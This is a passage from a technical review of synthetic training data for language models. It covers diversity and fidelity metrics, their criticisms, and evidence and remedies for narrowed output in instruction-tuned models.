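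Outliers distort both. A single odd text has no close neighbours, so its ball is huge and takes in texts that have nothing to do with it. Recall suffers badly if the generator produces a few strange texts, because their balls can cover human texts that it never came close to imitating. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, therefore proposed coverage, which uses only balls around the human examples:

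$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{number of human texts whose ball contains a generated text}}{\text{number of human texts}}.$$

MAUVE, a measure from 2021, gives a single number instead. It groups the embeddings of both datasets into clusters and calculates what share of each dataset falls in each cluster. Let $P$ be the list of shares for the generated texts, $Q$ the list for the human texts, and $R_\lambda=\lambda P+(1-\lambda)Q$ a mixture of the two. As $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1, the points

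$$\left(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,R_\lambda)},\;e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,R_\lambda)}\right)$$

trace a curve. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution stands in for another, and $c$ is a scaling constant, usually 5. MAUVE is the area under the curve, which is 1 if the two lists of shares are identical and close to 0 if the datasets have no cluster in common.

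One axis of the curve measures human text that the generator misses, and the other measures generated text unlike any human text. MAUVE is the area under the curve, so it combines the two into one number. Suppose that the human texts fall equally into two clusters and all the generated texts fall into one of them. The generator has narrowed, and MAUVE is about 0.28. If the human texts are instead all in one cluster and the generated texts are split equally between that cluster and another, the generator has broadened, but MAUVE is still about 0.28.

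### Fidelity and diversity as transport costs

*Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (Wang, Manole and colleagues, 2026) separates these two failures using optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. The Wasserstein distance, $W$, is the smallest average distance the generated texts must move through the embedding space to be distributed exactly like the reference set. Part of this distance, $N$, would remain even if each text could simply move to its nearest reference text. The rest, $W-N$, is the extra distance some texts must move to fill places that would otherwise stay empty.

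The two scores are

$$\text{fidelity}=e^{-N/\kappa},\qquad \text{diversity}=e^{-(W-N)/\kappa},$$

where $\kappa$ is the average distance between two random draws from the reference set. Dividing by $\kappa$ makes the scores independent of the scale of the embedding space. Both have a maximum of 1, and their product is $e^{-W/\kappa}$, so together they account for the whole distance between the datasets.

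Suppose that half of the reference texts lie at point 0 on a line and half at point 10. Two random draws come from different points half of the time, so $\kappa=5$. If all the synthetic texts lie at 0, each of them coincides with a reference text, which makes $N=0$ and fidelity 1. To match the reference set, half of them would have to move 10 units, so $W=5$ and diversity is $e^{-5/5}=0.37$. The same reference set gives these scores for other arrangements:

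| Synthetic texts | Fidelity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Half at 0, half at 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% at 0, 10% at 10 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| All at 0 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| All at 5 | 0.37 | 1.00 |

The second row illustrates an advantage over precision and recall. In their original definition, these depend only on whether each region contains any texts at all, so a dataset with 10% of its texts at point 10 would get full marks for both. (The version with balls is somewhat sensitive to proportions in practice, and Wang, Manole and colleagues got similar results from it on Wikipedia text.)

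The last row shows that a dataset that repeats one text gets a perfect diversity score if that text lies halfway between the reference points, because every copy is 5 units from each of them. Something similar could happen with a generator that keeps producing one generic answer about equally far from everything people wrote. The repetition would lower fidelity but not the diversity score, so the diversity score is only informative when fidelity is high.

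To test the scores on real text, Wang, Manole and colleagues assembled ten collections of research papers or Wikipedia articles, each with ten subject categories. They put half of every category into the reference set, then scored subsets of the remaining texts that contained from one to ten categories. Diversity rose with the number of categories in all ten collections, by 0.013 to 0.025 per category, while fidelity mostly stayed flat. In a separate test, they replaced categories from the reference with unrelated ones, such as computer science with physics, philosophy and art. Fidelity fell reliably but only slightly, by just under 0.01 per replacement, so replacing every category lowered it by only about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

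### An experiment with the size of the seed set

The same researchers then varied the number of seeds and kept the size of the synthetic dataset fixed. They used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems written by people, with about 7,400 training problems and 1,300 test problems. For the dataset with the fewest seeds, GPT-4.1 rewrote 0.1% of the training problems, about seven, 999 times each. For the dataset with the most, it rewrote 10%, about 740, nine times each. The other datasets used 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5% of the training problems as seeds. Each dataset also included its seeds.

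Wang, Manole and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 one seed at a time and instructed it to write a similar problem with new names and a new setting, using a high sampling temperature of 1.5. GPT-5.2 then solved the problems step by step. When an answer was negative or not a whole number, GPT-5.4 adjusted the figures in the problem until the answer was a positive integer. The researchers trained a small student model, the base model Llama-3.2-1B, on each dataset and tested it on the GSM8K test problems.

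The reference set was synthetic too. GPT-4.1's style differs from that of the human-written problems in GSM8K, so every problem it rewrites is some distance from the human ones, even when the mathematical structure is the same. Comparing against the human problems would have mixed this difference in style with the differences in structure that the experiment was about. GPT-4.1 therefore rewrote each of the 7,400 training problems once, and only these rewrites served as the reference. Both sides of the comparison then had the same style, so its effect on the scores largely cancelled out.

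Any narrowing that GPT-4.1 introduces into all its rewrites also cancels out. If the model always used names from the same short list or simplified awkward situations, the reference set would have the same fault and the diversity score would not change. The experiment measures what is lost by using fewer seeds with a given generator, not what is lost by using that generator in place of human authors.

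Diversity and the students' accuracy both rose with the number of seeds. Across the seven datasets, the correlation between diversity and accuracy was $r=0.973$ ($p<0.001$). Fidelity had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy ($r=-0.670$, $p=0.099$). With only seven datasets, both estimates are imprecise. The usual 95% interval for diversity runs from about 0.82 to nearly 1, which is still strong. For fidelity it runs from about −0.95 to 0.17, so a substantial negative relationship remains possible.

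The high correlation also doesn't prove that the diversity score adds information beyond the number of seeds. Wang, Manole and colleagues controlled diversity only through the number of seeds, and both the score and the accuracy rose with it. A stronger test would compare datasets grown from equally many seeds by different methods. Still, when the prompt asked for close variants, 999 rewrites of each seed did not make up for having fewer seeds, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few examples are enough for any generator and any prompt.

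The student trained on the reference set, which has one rewrite of every training problem, did better than a student trained on the original GSM8K problems. The same was true of a larger student, Llama-3.2-3B. The reason may be GPT-5.2's carefully explained solutions more than the problems, but rewriting evidently did no great harm when the seeds were varied enough.

### Why the seeds make a poor yardstick

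Few people who start from a small seed set have 7,400 human problems to build a reference from. The seed set itself is a poor substitute because it can easily miss rare subjects. A subject that makes up one request in 1,000 has only a 16% chance of appearing in a random sample of 175, and the hand-written seeds in *Self-Instruct* weren't even a random sample. If the generator produces requests about a missing subject in exactly the right proportion, they will probably still count as drift because no seed resembles them.

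Measuring against the seeds also rewards copying. A dataset that repeated each of the 175 seeds 300 times would get a fidelity and a diversity of exactly 1, although training on it would be pointless. It is better to keep some human texts out of the prompts and measure against those. It also helps to score a second batch of human texts the same way, as Wang, Manole and colleagues did in their experiment with subject categories, because this shows what a perfect imitation would score.

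Even with a good reference set, a generated text may be far from all the human ones either because it is about something new or because it is nonsense. Greenstein and colleagues ran into this problem when they used diversity measures to steer generation as well as to evaluate the result. Some of their requests required several function calls in a row, each with its own dates, places or identifiers. Selecting for diverse values in every call raised the diversity scores but made too many of the combinations implausible, so they did it for only one call per request. Anyone who relies on a diversity score therefore needs to check separately whether the texts make sense.

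The choice of embedding model can also change the result. Su and colleagues repeated their Wikipedia test with three models meant to capture meaning. Mean pairwise distance was weak on both variety and balance with the first model, reasonable on both with the second, and strong on balance but weak on variety with the third. With a model trained to recognise writing style, the measures did not capture differences in subject at all. That is appropriate for a style model, but it means that a claim about diversity is incomplete without the name of the embedding model.

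The number of texts also affects the measurements. The Vendi score can't exceed the number of texts, so comparing 175 seeds with 52,000 generated tasks makes sense only with samples of 175 from the larger set. Nearest-neighbour distances shrink as a dataset grows, because more texts fill the same space.

### The case against current measures

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argue that all current measures of fidelity and diversity are flawed. They tested six pairs of measures, including precision and recall, and density and coverage, on simple artificial distributions for which the right answer is known. (Density is a fidelity measure that counts how many balls around real examples each generated one falls into.) They checked each measure against 30 criteria, such as whether its score moves in the right direction as a generator gets worse, or is close to 0 or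 1 in extreme cases. The best fidelity measure, density, met 18 criteria, and the best diversity measures met 13.

Some of the failures are directly relevant to synthetic text. In one test, the real data formed two separate groups and the generated data formed a single wide one that covered both. All six diversity measures failed. In another, the real and generated data differed greatly in one dimension and not at all in many others, and every measure failed because the matching dimensions outweighed the one that differed. Text embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a generator could presumably get one important property of the text badly wrong without much effect on these scores. All the measures also changed with dataset size, many of them even at around 10,000 examples.

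Räisä and colleagues conclude that none of the measures can show whether a generator is good in absolute terms and that even comparisons between generators require care, though they accept that an imperfect measure can be useful if its users know where it fails. They defend their artificial tests against the objection that they are unrealistic by arguing that a measure that fails in simple cases is unlikely to work in complicated ones. This is a fair answer for failures as basic as missing a whole group, but it is less convincing for some of the other tests, such as telling a sphere from a surrounding ring, which may have no counterpart in text. Wang, Manole and colleagues, whose transport-based scores came later and were not among the six pairs, acknowledge the criticism but don't offer a solution.

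Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025) replied directly in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*. They trace many failures to a few examples with too much influence. If two of three generated examples fall into many balls and the third is worthless, density can still be a perfect 1. They cap each example's contribution, which lowers the score to 2/3. They also limit the size of the balls when measuring fidelity. Finally, they calibrate density and coverage so that 0.4 means "as good as a dataset with 40% good examples and 60% bad ones", which provides the absolute interpretation that Räisä and colleagues had found missing.

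*GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026), their second reply, addresses a problem the first left unsolved. In high-dimensional spaces, a few points, called hubs, tend to be among the nearest neighbours of very many others, including unrelated ones, while many points are not among the nearest neighbours of any other. A hub can make a dataset look much closer to the reference than it is. In one set of generated bedroom pictures, a single picture fell within the neighbourhoods of 64 real ones, but only four after Salvy and colleagues rescaled the distances to compensate. With this correction, their fidelity measure met 23 of the 30 criteria instead of 18, and their coverage measure met 22 instead of 18.

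Nearly all of this evidence comes from images and artificial data, so it is unclear how much the correction would help with text. In one image experiment, Salvy and colleagues turned on guidance, a setting that makes an image generator's output more realistic but less varied, much as a low temperature does for text. The uncorrected coverage score from their own 2025 method rose from 0.64 to 0.83, misleadingly suggesting more variety, while the corrected score fell from 0.79 to 0.55.

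## The view that instruction-tuned models repeat themselves

A synthetic dataset can be narrow even before anyone trains a model on it or puts any of it back into a prompt. Many researchers think instruction-tuned models normally produce narrow datasets, because the training that makes these models helpful also concentrates their output on a few typical answers. If they are right, a developer who asks for ten times as much data mostly gets more examples like the ones they already have.

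The most recent figures come from the seedless experiment by Singh and colleagues, published in October 2026. Requesting one item at a time had produced near-total repetition, so they had the models fit as many items as possible into each reply. They built datasets of up to 20,000 items from eight short descriptions, including one for used-car advertisements in Serbian. They calculated diversity (DCScore) on 2,000 items from each dataset so that scores would be comparable across sizes. As the datasets grew from 2,000 to 20,000 items, diversity fell by 15% for Claude Opus 5, 8% for GLM-5.3 and 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and stayed roughly flat for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

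DeepSeek's flat line is not reassuring, because almost a fifth of its prompts were exact duplicates at every size. For Claude Opus 5, the share of exact duplicates stayed at about 8% while diversity fell, so the added repetition was evidently in content rather than exact wording. This is probably because generating 20,000 items takes many replies, and each new reply starts again from the same likely questions. Requirements about tone or format, which most real projects have, lowered the diversity of all five models by another 15% to 22%.

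Singh and colleagues were comparing these models with their own product, whose diversity rose by 7% over the same range. But they gave the competitors only plain requests, without the lists of topics or characters that a careful developer might add. Their product also scored 7.5 out of 10 for relevance to the request, against 8.9 for Claude Opus 5, so some of its extra variety may be off-topic.

### How a taste for typical text sharpens the distribution

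Part of the explanation follows from the mathematics of preference training. For a given prompt, this training looks for the distribution $\pi$ over answers $y$ that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ is the price of moving away from it. Since the probabilities have to add up to 1, the calculation needs a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. Setting the derivative for each $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

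$$r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-\beta-\lambda=0,$$

and solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\,e^{-1-\lambda/\beta}.$$

The last factor is the same for every answer and only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dropping it gives Aboulalaâ's formula, $\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$.

According to this formula, answers with equal rewards keep the proportions they had before. If raters liked three jokes equally, training would leave their relative frequencies alone. Variety among equally good answers disappears only if the reward favours some of them for another reason. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this reason is typicality. People tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, so the reward contains a bonus for whatever the base model already considers probable:

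$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y).$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the answer and $\alpha$ is the strength of the taste for typical text. Substituting this into the solution gives

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the three jokes are equally good, with base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that $\alpha=2\beta$. The exponent is then 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing each by their sum, 0.16, gives new probabilities of 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The most common joke was 2.5 times as likely as the least common before training and is now almost 16 times as likely. The effect resembles cutting the temperature to a third, except that it applies to whole answers instead of single tokens.

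To check that the bonus exists, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and correctness rating. Raters tended to find the answer with the higher base-model probability more helpful, and the researchers estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another (both ±0.07). This is good evidence of a preference for predictable text, but equally correct answers aren't necessarily equally good, and the more predictable one may often be clearer. The estimates also can't be used in the formula to predict how much variety training destroys, because they are based on log-probability per token and the formula needs the log-probability of the whole answer.

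*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) gives an example of typicality in practice. Google's Gemma models keep naming characters Elara, while other models favour Elias. A finding from *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) fits the typicality account less well. Post-training made a model's writing more predictable but hardly increased its preference for predictable writing when it judged texts. If training passed on the raters' taste, one might expect the model's judgements to change too.

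### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training. The most probable reply to a request for one joke about coffee is the most typical joke, but the most probable reply to a request for five is a typical list, which contains different jokes. They also ask for the probability of each joke, hoping that the model will reproduce the distribution of jokes it learned in pretraining.

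They tested this on poems, stories and jokes with models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, collecting 30 answers per prompt. The scores are mean pairwise distances between embeddings, expressed as percentages.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Five answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

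The full method made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as single requests did, but most of the gain came from asking for a list. For jokes, the plain list accounted for 89% of the gain. Human raters also saw little benefit from adding probabilities to the list of jokes. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), they rated the jokes 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for the plain list and 3.01 for the full method. The probabilities helped more with poems, which were rated 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39 respectively.

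*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that the method from *Verbalized Sampling* did about as well as a plain request for all possible answers, or worse. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o's first 100 answers covered 93% of the valid answers with the plain request and 78% with the original *Verbalized Sampling* prompt. A small Llama model covered 92% and 89%, respectively.

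The version of *Verbalized Sampling* submitted to a 2026 conference tests prompting methods for generating training data. GPT-4.1 wrote 1,000 competition mathematics questions under each method, another model solved them, and a small student model trained on the results. The student's average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 40.7% before training. Training on questions requested one at a time lowered it to 34.5%, while questions from a plain list raised it to 42.1% and questions from a list with probabilities raised it to 45.5%. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the questions, the list with probabilities had almost no advantage over the plain one (42.8% against 42.5%). Requesting questions one at a time lowered accuracy with both generators, so the evidence for asking for several items at once is stronger than the evidence for asking for probabilities.

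The method increased diversity 1.5 to 2 times as much in larger models as in smaller ones. This suggests that tuning preserves much of a model's variety but makes it hard to elicit with an ordinary request. Zhang and colleagues estimate that their prompts recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity.

### Different models with similar answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that mixing generators restores less variety than one might hope, because different models often give similar answers. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and had 25 models answer each one 50 times. Answers by the same model to the same request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page,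 and models from DeepSeek and OpenAI used some of the same phrases to advertise phone cases. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared training data, or training on other models' output, as possible causes, but the companies don't publish enough detail to test this.

As a baseline for judging a similarity of 0.8, Jiang and colleagues gave the figure for random pairs of answers to different requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same question would be more similar than that. They obtained the original answers of 43 models and looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Ordinary pairs of answers to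 the same request exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the convergence was real but smaller than it had seemed.

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a plot of metaphors about time, which appeared to form two clusters around "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and had another model label what each of the 750 answers compared time to. They found one dominant image and many rare ones. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers (90.2% in the original data) and weavers in 13.6%. Many of the rarer images came from answers that gave several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave only one, 85% used a river, and the effective number of different images was 1.86. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so it makes the problem look worse than it usually is.

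Nobody has yet collected human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried in a small pilot with paid volunteers, but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models. It is therefore uncertain how much narrower the models' answers are than human writing. Comparing time to a river is an ancient habit, and people might do it nearly as often as models do. Either way, the repetition is a problem for a developer who needs 750 different metaphors, and using 15 models from three companies did not solve it.

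Changing the prompt helped somewhat. When Schaeffer and colleagues opened the request with "You are a poet known for startling, unexpected imagery", the embeddings of the pooled answers spread over almost three times as many effective dimensions. But the effective number of ideas per topic rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance. The new prompts apparently varied the expression more than the ideas, although the most common idea's share did fall from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify.

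### Where the variety goes

Instruction tuning usually has several stages, and the typicality account concerns only those that use preference data. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much diversity was lost at each stage in Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released the intermediate versions. They compared 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summaries, programs and stories, with 16 outputs per prompt. The "Think" models reason before answering, the "Instruct" models answer directly, and the "RL-Zero" models skip the first two stages. The table gives changes in mean pairwise distance as percentages of the base model's value.

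| Model line | Fine-tuning on examples | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its diversity before any training on preference data. Its first stage trained it to imitate a narrow synthetic dataset, about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models. Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources, and it lost less diversity at this stage and more when training on preference pairs began. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data matters more than the name of the method, which may explain why others have blamed different stages. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes an analysis in which fine-tuning on examples preserved diversity and preference training reduced it. The two Olmo lines are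 hard to compare, though, because the developers trained Instruct from the fine-tuned Think model, so Instruct's first-stage figure combines a collapse in diversity with a partial recovery.

Measures of wording would not have shown the loss. On story prompts, Think's lexical diversity score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, meaning that its stories became more similar even though their wording became more varied. Turning off the reasoning step did not restore the lost diversity.

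Some of the lost diversity was worthless. A base model's output can be diverse because it makes many different mistakes, and training it to answer correctly removes that diversity. When Karouzos and colleagues repeated the calculation with only correct outputs, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% remained on one set of programming problems. RL-Zero's high diversity also came with weaker performance on tasks its training did not reward. A judge model rated its stories no better than the base model's, but preferred those of Think and Instruct to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

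A stronger generator does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time", and a judge model labelled eight features of each story, such as its location, genre and main character's name. The stories became more varied with model size among the base models but less varied among the tuned models. Asking for several stories in one reply made the tuned models' stories more varied, but still less varied than the base models' stories.

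Springer and colleagues attribute this to the tuning data, which covers fewer subjects than the pretraining data. A larger model fits that data more closely, including its narrow choice of subjects. Diversity also fell as models fitted the tuning data better and as they trained on more tuning examples, which supports this explanation.

The same researchers also tried a remedy. During pretraining, they put a short annotation with the topic, genre and similar details in front of each document. Tuning then taught the model to write an answer that matched a given annotation, but did not change how it chose annotations. In use, the model first wrote an annotation and then a matching answer. In a 2.5-billion-parameter model, this closed about 85% of the diversity gap on the story test. But the method requires pretraining a model on annotated documents, which rules it out for most people who generate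 datasets.

### Describing a distribution without drawing from it

Generating a dataset one request at a time relies on each reply being a fair draw from a suitably varied distribution. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested this with simple targets. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 200 separate times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and 78% of the replies were 42. When they ruled out 42, the most common reply was 37, at 52%. When they asked it to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%, it chose A every time. Five other model families also returned certain numbers disproportionately often, though not always the same ones.

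Raising the temperature can't fix this. In some of the tests, the raw scores of the top two options differed by more than 14, which makes the leading option over a million times as likely as the other at a temperature of 1. At 2, the maximum that OpenAI allows, it is still about a thousand times as likely. Getting a 70/30 split from a gap of 14 would require a temperature of about 17, at which almost any text would turn into nonsense.

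Yet GPT-4o could describe the distributions well. Jang and colleagues measured errors by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Choosing A every time in the 70/30 case gives an error of 0.3. Across five targets, eight kinds of prompt that asked for one answer at a time gave average errors of 0.43 to 0.52. The error was 0.03 when the model instead wrote out a whole list of examples or the probabilities themselves. On 100 opinion questions from real surveys, asking for the distribution of answers gave an error of 0.22, compared with 0.46 for simulating 100 respondents one by one.

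For survey answers or star ratings, a developer can therefore ask the model for the share of each option, then sample from those shares with an ordinary random-number generator. This method won't produce 50,000 stories, because no model can list the probability of every possible story. But it could still set the proportions of genres or subjects.

Base models sampled better than tuned ones, but still not well. Tuning raised the average error from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5. Mistral's developers describe its tuning as supervised fine-tuning without preference training, so its increase, like the result for Olmo's Think models, needs an explanation other than raters' taste. In OLMo-2, an earlier generation of Olmo, the error grew at every stage, from 0.24 for the base model to 0.44 at the end. Further training on code and other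 text without instructions did not increase the error, so the harm seems specific to instruction tuning.

### Fine-tuning that restores diversity

None of this means that fine-tuning always narrows a model. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured how often two independent answers to the same prompt coincide. If a distribution $p$ gives answer $y$ the probability $p(y)$, its collision probability is

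$$C(p)=\sum_y p(y)^2,$$

and the collision ratio is $R=C(\text{model})/C(\text{humans})$. A ratio of 1 means the model repeats itself as often as people repeat one another, and a ratio of 2 means it has half as many effective choices. For example, if people split evenly over four answers, $C$ is 0.25. A model that gives one of these 90% of the time and another 10% of the time has a $C$ of 0.82 and a ratio of about 3.3.

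Skobelev, Fithian and Han fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on answers from three large social surveys. Three of the four started with median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, and with enough data all four came close to 1. The researchers then repeated the experiment with human solutions to programming problems, counting similar programs as partial collisions. The initial ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than people. Fine-tuning moved the ratios towards 1 from both above and below.

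They also prove that the two collision probabilities can differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. A model that imitates the human data closely enough must therefore repeat itself about as often as people do. The bound is loose, since even a divergence of 0.01 allows a difference of 0.1. It also doesn't ensure that the model keeps rare answers, because an answer with a share of 1% contributes only 0.0001 to the collision probability and could disappear with little change in that probability.

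These results agree with those for Olmo and Qwen, because in each case the tuned model takes on the variety of its tuning data, wide or narrow. They are less helpful to someone with 175 seeds, because Skobelev and colleagues needed many human answers from the distribution they wanted to reproduce. A developer who has those may not need synthetic data.

### Rewriting the same text again and again

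Repeated processing can add to the narrowing even when the model never changes. With greedy decoding, the rephrasing chains of Geng and colleagues soon began to loop, because a given sentence always leads to the same next one. Once a sentence recurs, the chain endlessly repeats the sentences that followed it the first time. With random sampling, a recurring sentence can lead to a different one, so a repeat doesn't force the chain into a loop.

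Geng and colleagues ran sampled chains for 500 steps with GPT-4o-mini, starting from the opening sentences of 450 book summaries, film scripts and news stories. The chains averaged 24 to 31 different sentences after 50 steps and 104 to 163 after 500. In the last 50 steps, 66% to 76% of the chains produced at least one sentence that had not appeared before, while 5% to 11% had shrunk to three or fewer different sentences.

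In a separate analysis, which excluded the few chains with too little repetition or variety to model, Geng and colleagues estimated that a chain spends 62% to 74% of its time on a core of about ten sentences. The counts treat any change of wording as a new sentence, so they are a poor measure of whether the meaning changed. Longer opening sentences generally led to more variety, presumably because there are more ways to rephrase them. Alternating between two prompts or two models also increased variety, but some sentences still recurred.

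An earlier study followed the content of such chains instead of counting sentences. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, named after the children's game of passing on a whispered message, passed 20 human-written texts through 50 steps, with five runs per text. The model had to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. At each step they measured the text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, and they summarised each set of chains by fitting a line:

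$$\text{final value}=I+s\times\text{initial value}.$$

If the slope $s$ is 0, all texts end up at the same value wherever they started, and the pull is strongest. The point of attraction is the value that the line leaves unchanged, $I/(1-s)$. For example, if positivity is measured from −1 to 1, with $I=0.4$ and $s=0.2$, the point of attraction is 0.5. The gloomiest possible text would move to 0.2 and the most cheerful to 0.6, shrinking the gap between them from 2 points to 0.4.

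The texts often kept changing after the first step, so the output of a single request was a poor predictor of a chain's later outputs. The pull was stronger for toxicity than for length, and stronger when the instructions were more open-ended. A model asked to preserve the meaning stayed closer to the original than one asked only to take inspiration from it. Seed expansion is similarly open-ended, so filling its prompts with the model's own earlier output is risky. *Self-Instruct* guarded against this with a quota of human seeds, whereas these chains had human text only at the first step.

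## Bringing variety in from outside the generator

When a program sends a tuned model the same request 50,000 times, all the variety in the dataset has to come from the model. If the model keeps giving the same few answers, the program can send 50,000 different requests instead. In *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (2024), Ge, Chan and colleagues point out that one prompt yields one example, apart from the limited variety that sampling adds, so a billion different examples require a billion different prompts. Developers have varied their prompts using word lists, invented characters, human documents and records of what the model has already written. Others have kept the prompt the same and changed the model.

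### Drafts from a base model

In Zhu and colleagues' BARE (Base-Refine) method, a base model writes drafts, which a tuned model then corrects. For school mathematics, the prompt described the kind of problem needed, gave three human-written examples with answers, and ended with the line that marks the start of a new example. The 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 then continued with a fourth problem. All 1,000 requests used the same three examples, so the drafts varied only through sampling. The tuned model then received each draft with instructions to correct errors, remove ambiguities and match the style of the examples without changing the theme.

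In one draft, 45 pupils were going on a trip in buses that held 23 each. The base model answered that the school needed one bus and the other 22 pupils could take the school's van, which the question hadn't mentioned. The tuned model added that the school had no van and corrected the answer to two buses.

The mean cosine similarity between problems was 0.313 for the base model and 0.421 for its tuned version, although the tuned version ran at a higher temperature. Refinement barely changed the variety of the base drafts. Zhu and colleagues then trained a small Llama model on 1,000 problems from each source and tested it on 500 problems from GSM8K.

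| Drafts | Refinement | Mean similarity | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | – | – | 21.8% |
| Human authors of GSM8K | – | – | 26.6% |
| GPT-4o | – | 0.427 | 22.4% |
| Tuned Llama | – | 0.421 | 17.8% |
| Base Llama | – | 0.313 | 22.4% |
| Tuned Llama | Tuned Llama | 0.422 | 25.4% |
| Tuned Llama | GPT-4o | 0.421 | 30.8% |
| Base Llama | Tuned Llama | 0.305 | 29.8% |
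| Base Llama | GPT-4o | 0.302 | 35.8% |

With the same refiner, students trained on the base model's drafts scored 4.4 to 5 points higher than those trained on the tuned model's drafts. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so neither gap is conclusive alone, though both are in the same direction. Refinement mattered at least as much. A student trained on GPT-4o's own problems scored 22.4%, while one trained on the tuned Llama's problems, refined by GPT-4o, scored 30.8%. The two datasets were about equally repetitive, so diversity can't explain that difference. Zhu and colleagues also report two scores for the tuned Llama's unrefined problems, 17.8% in the main results and 22.4% in a later table, which is another reason to be cautious about small gaps.

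The advantage over tuned drafts also depended on having very few seeds. When Zhu and colleagues drew the three examples at random from a larger seed set, the tuned model alone caught up with BARE at about 100 seeds. A person could write 100 examples in about a day, at the speed Honovich and colleagues estimated. So for school mathematics, a day of human writing apparently provided as much useful variety as the base model did.

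The base model was less diverse than the tuned one on a coding task, which was to predict a program's output from a description of what it should do. Mean similarity was 0.468 for the base model and 0.389 for the tuned one, because the base model copied phrases from the three examples. A student trained on BARE data from the 70-billion-parameter models scored 25.6%, compared with 26.0% for one trained on data from the tuned model alone. Access is also an obstacle, since companies generally don't offer the base versions of their strongest commercial models.

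### A tuned model with an empty prompt

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Magpie*, generated data from a tuned model without seeds or a topic. Chat software puts one marker before the user's message and another before the model's answer. Xu and colleagues gave Llama 3 only the first marker, and it generated a message that a user might plausibly send. Their program then added the second marker, and the model answered the message. They collected about four million instructions this way and selected 300,000 for training.

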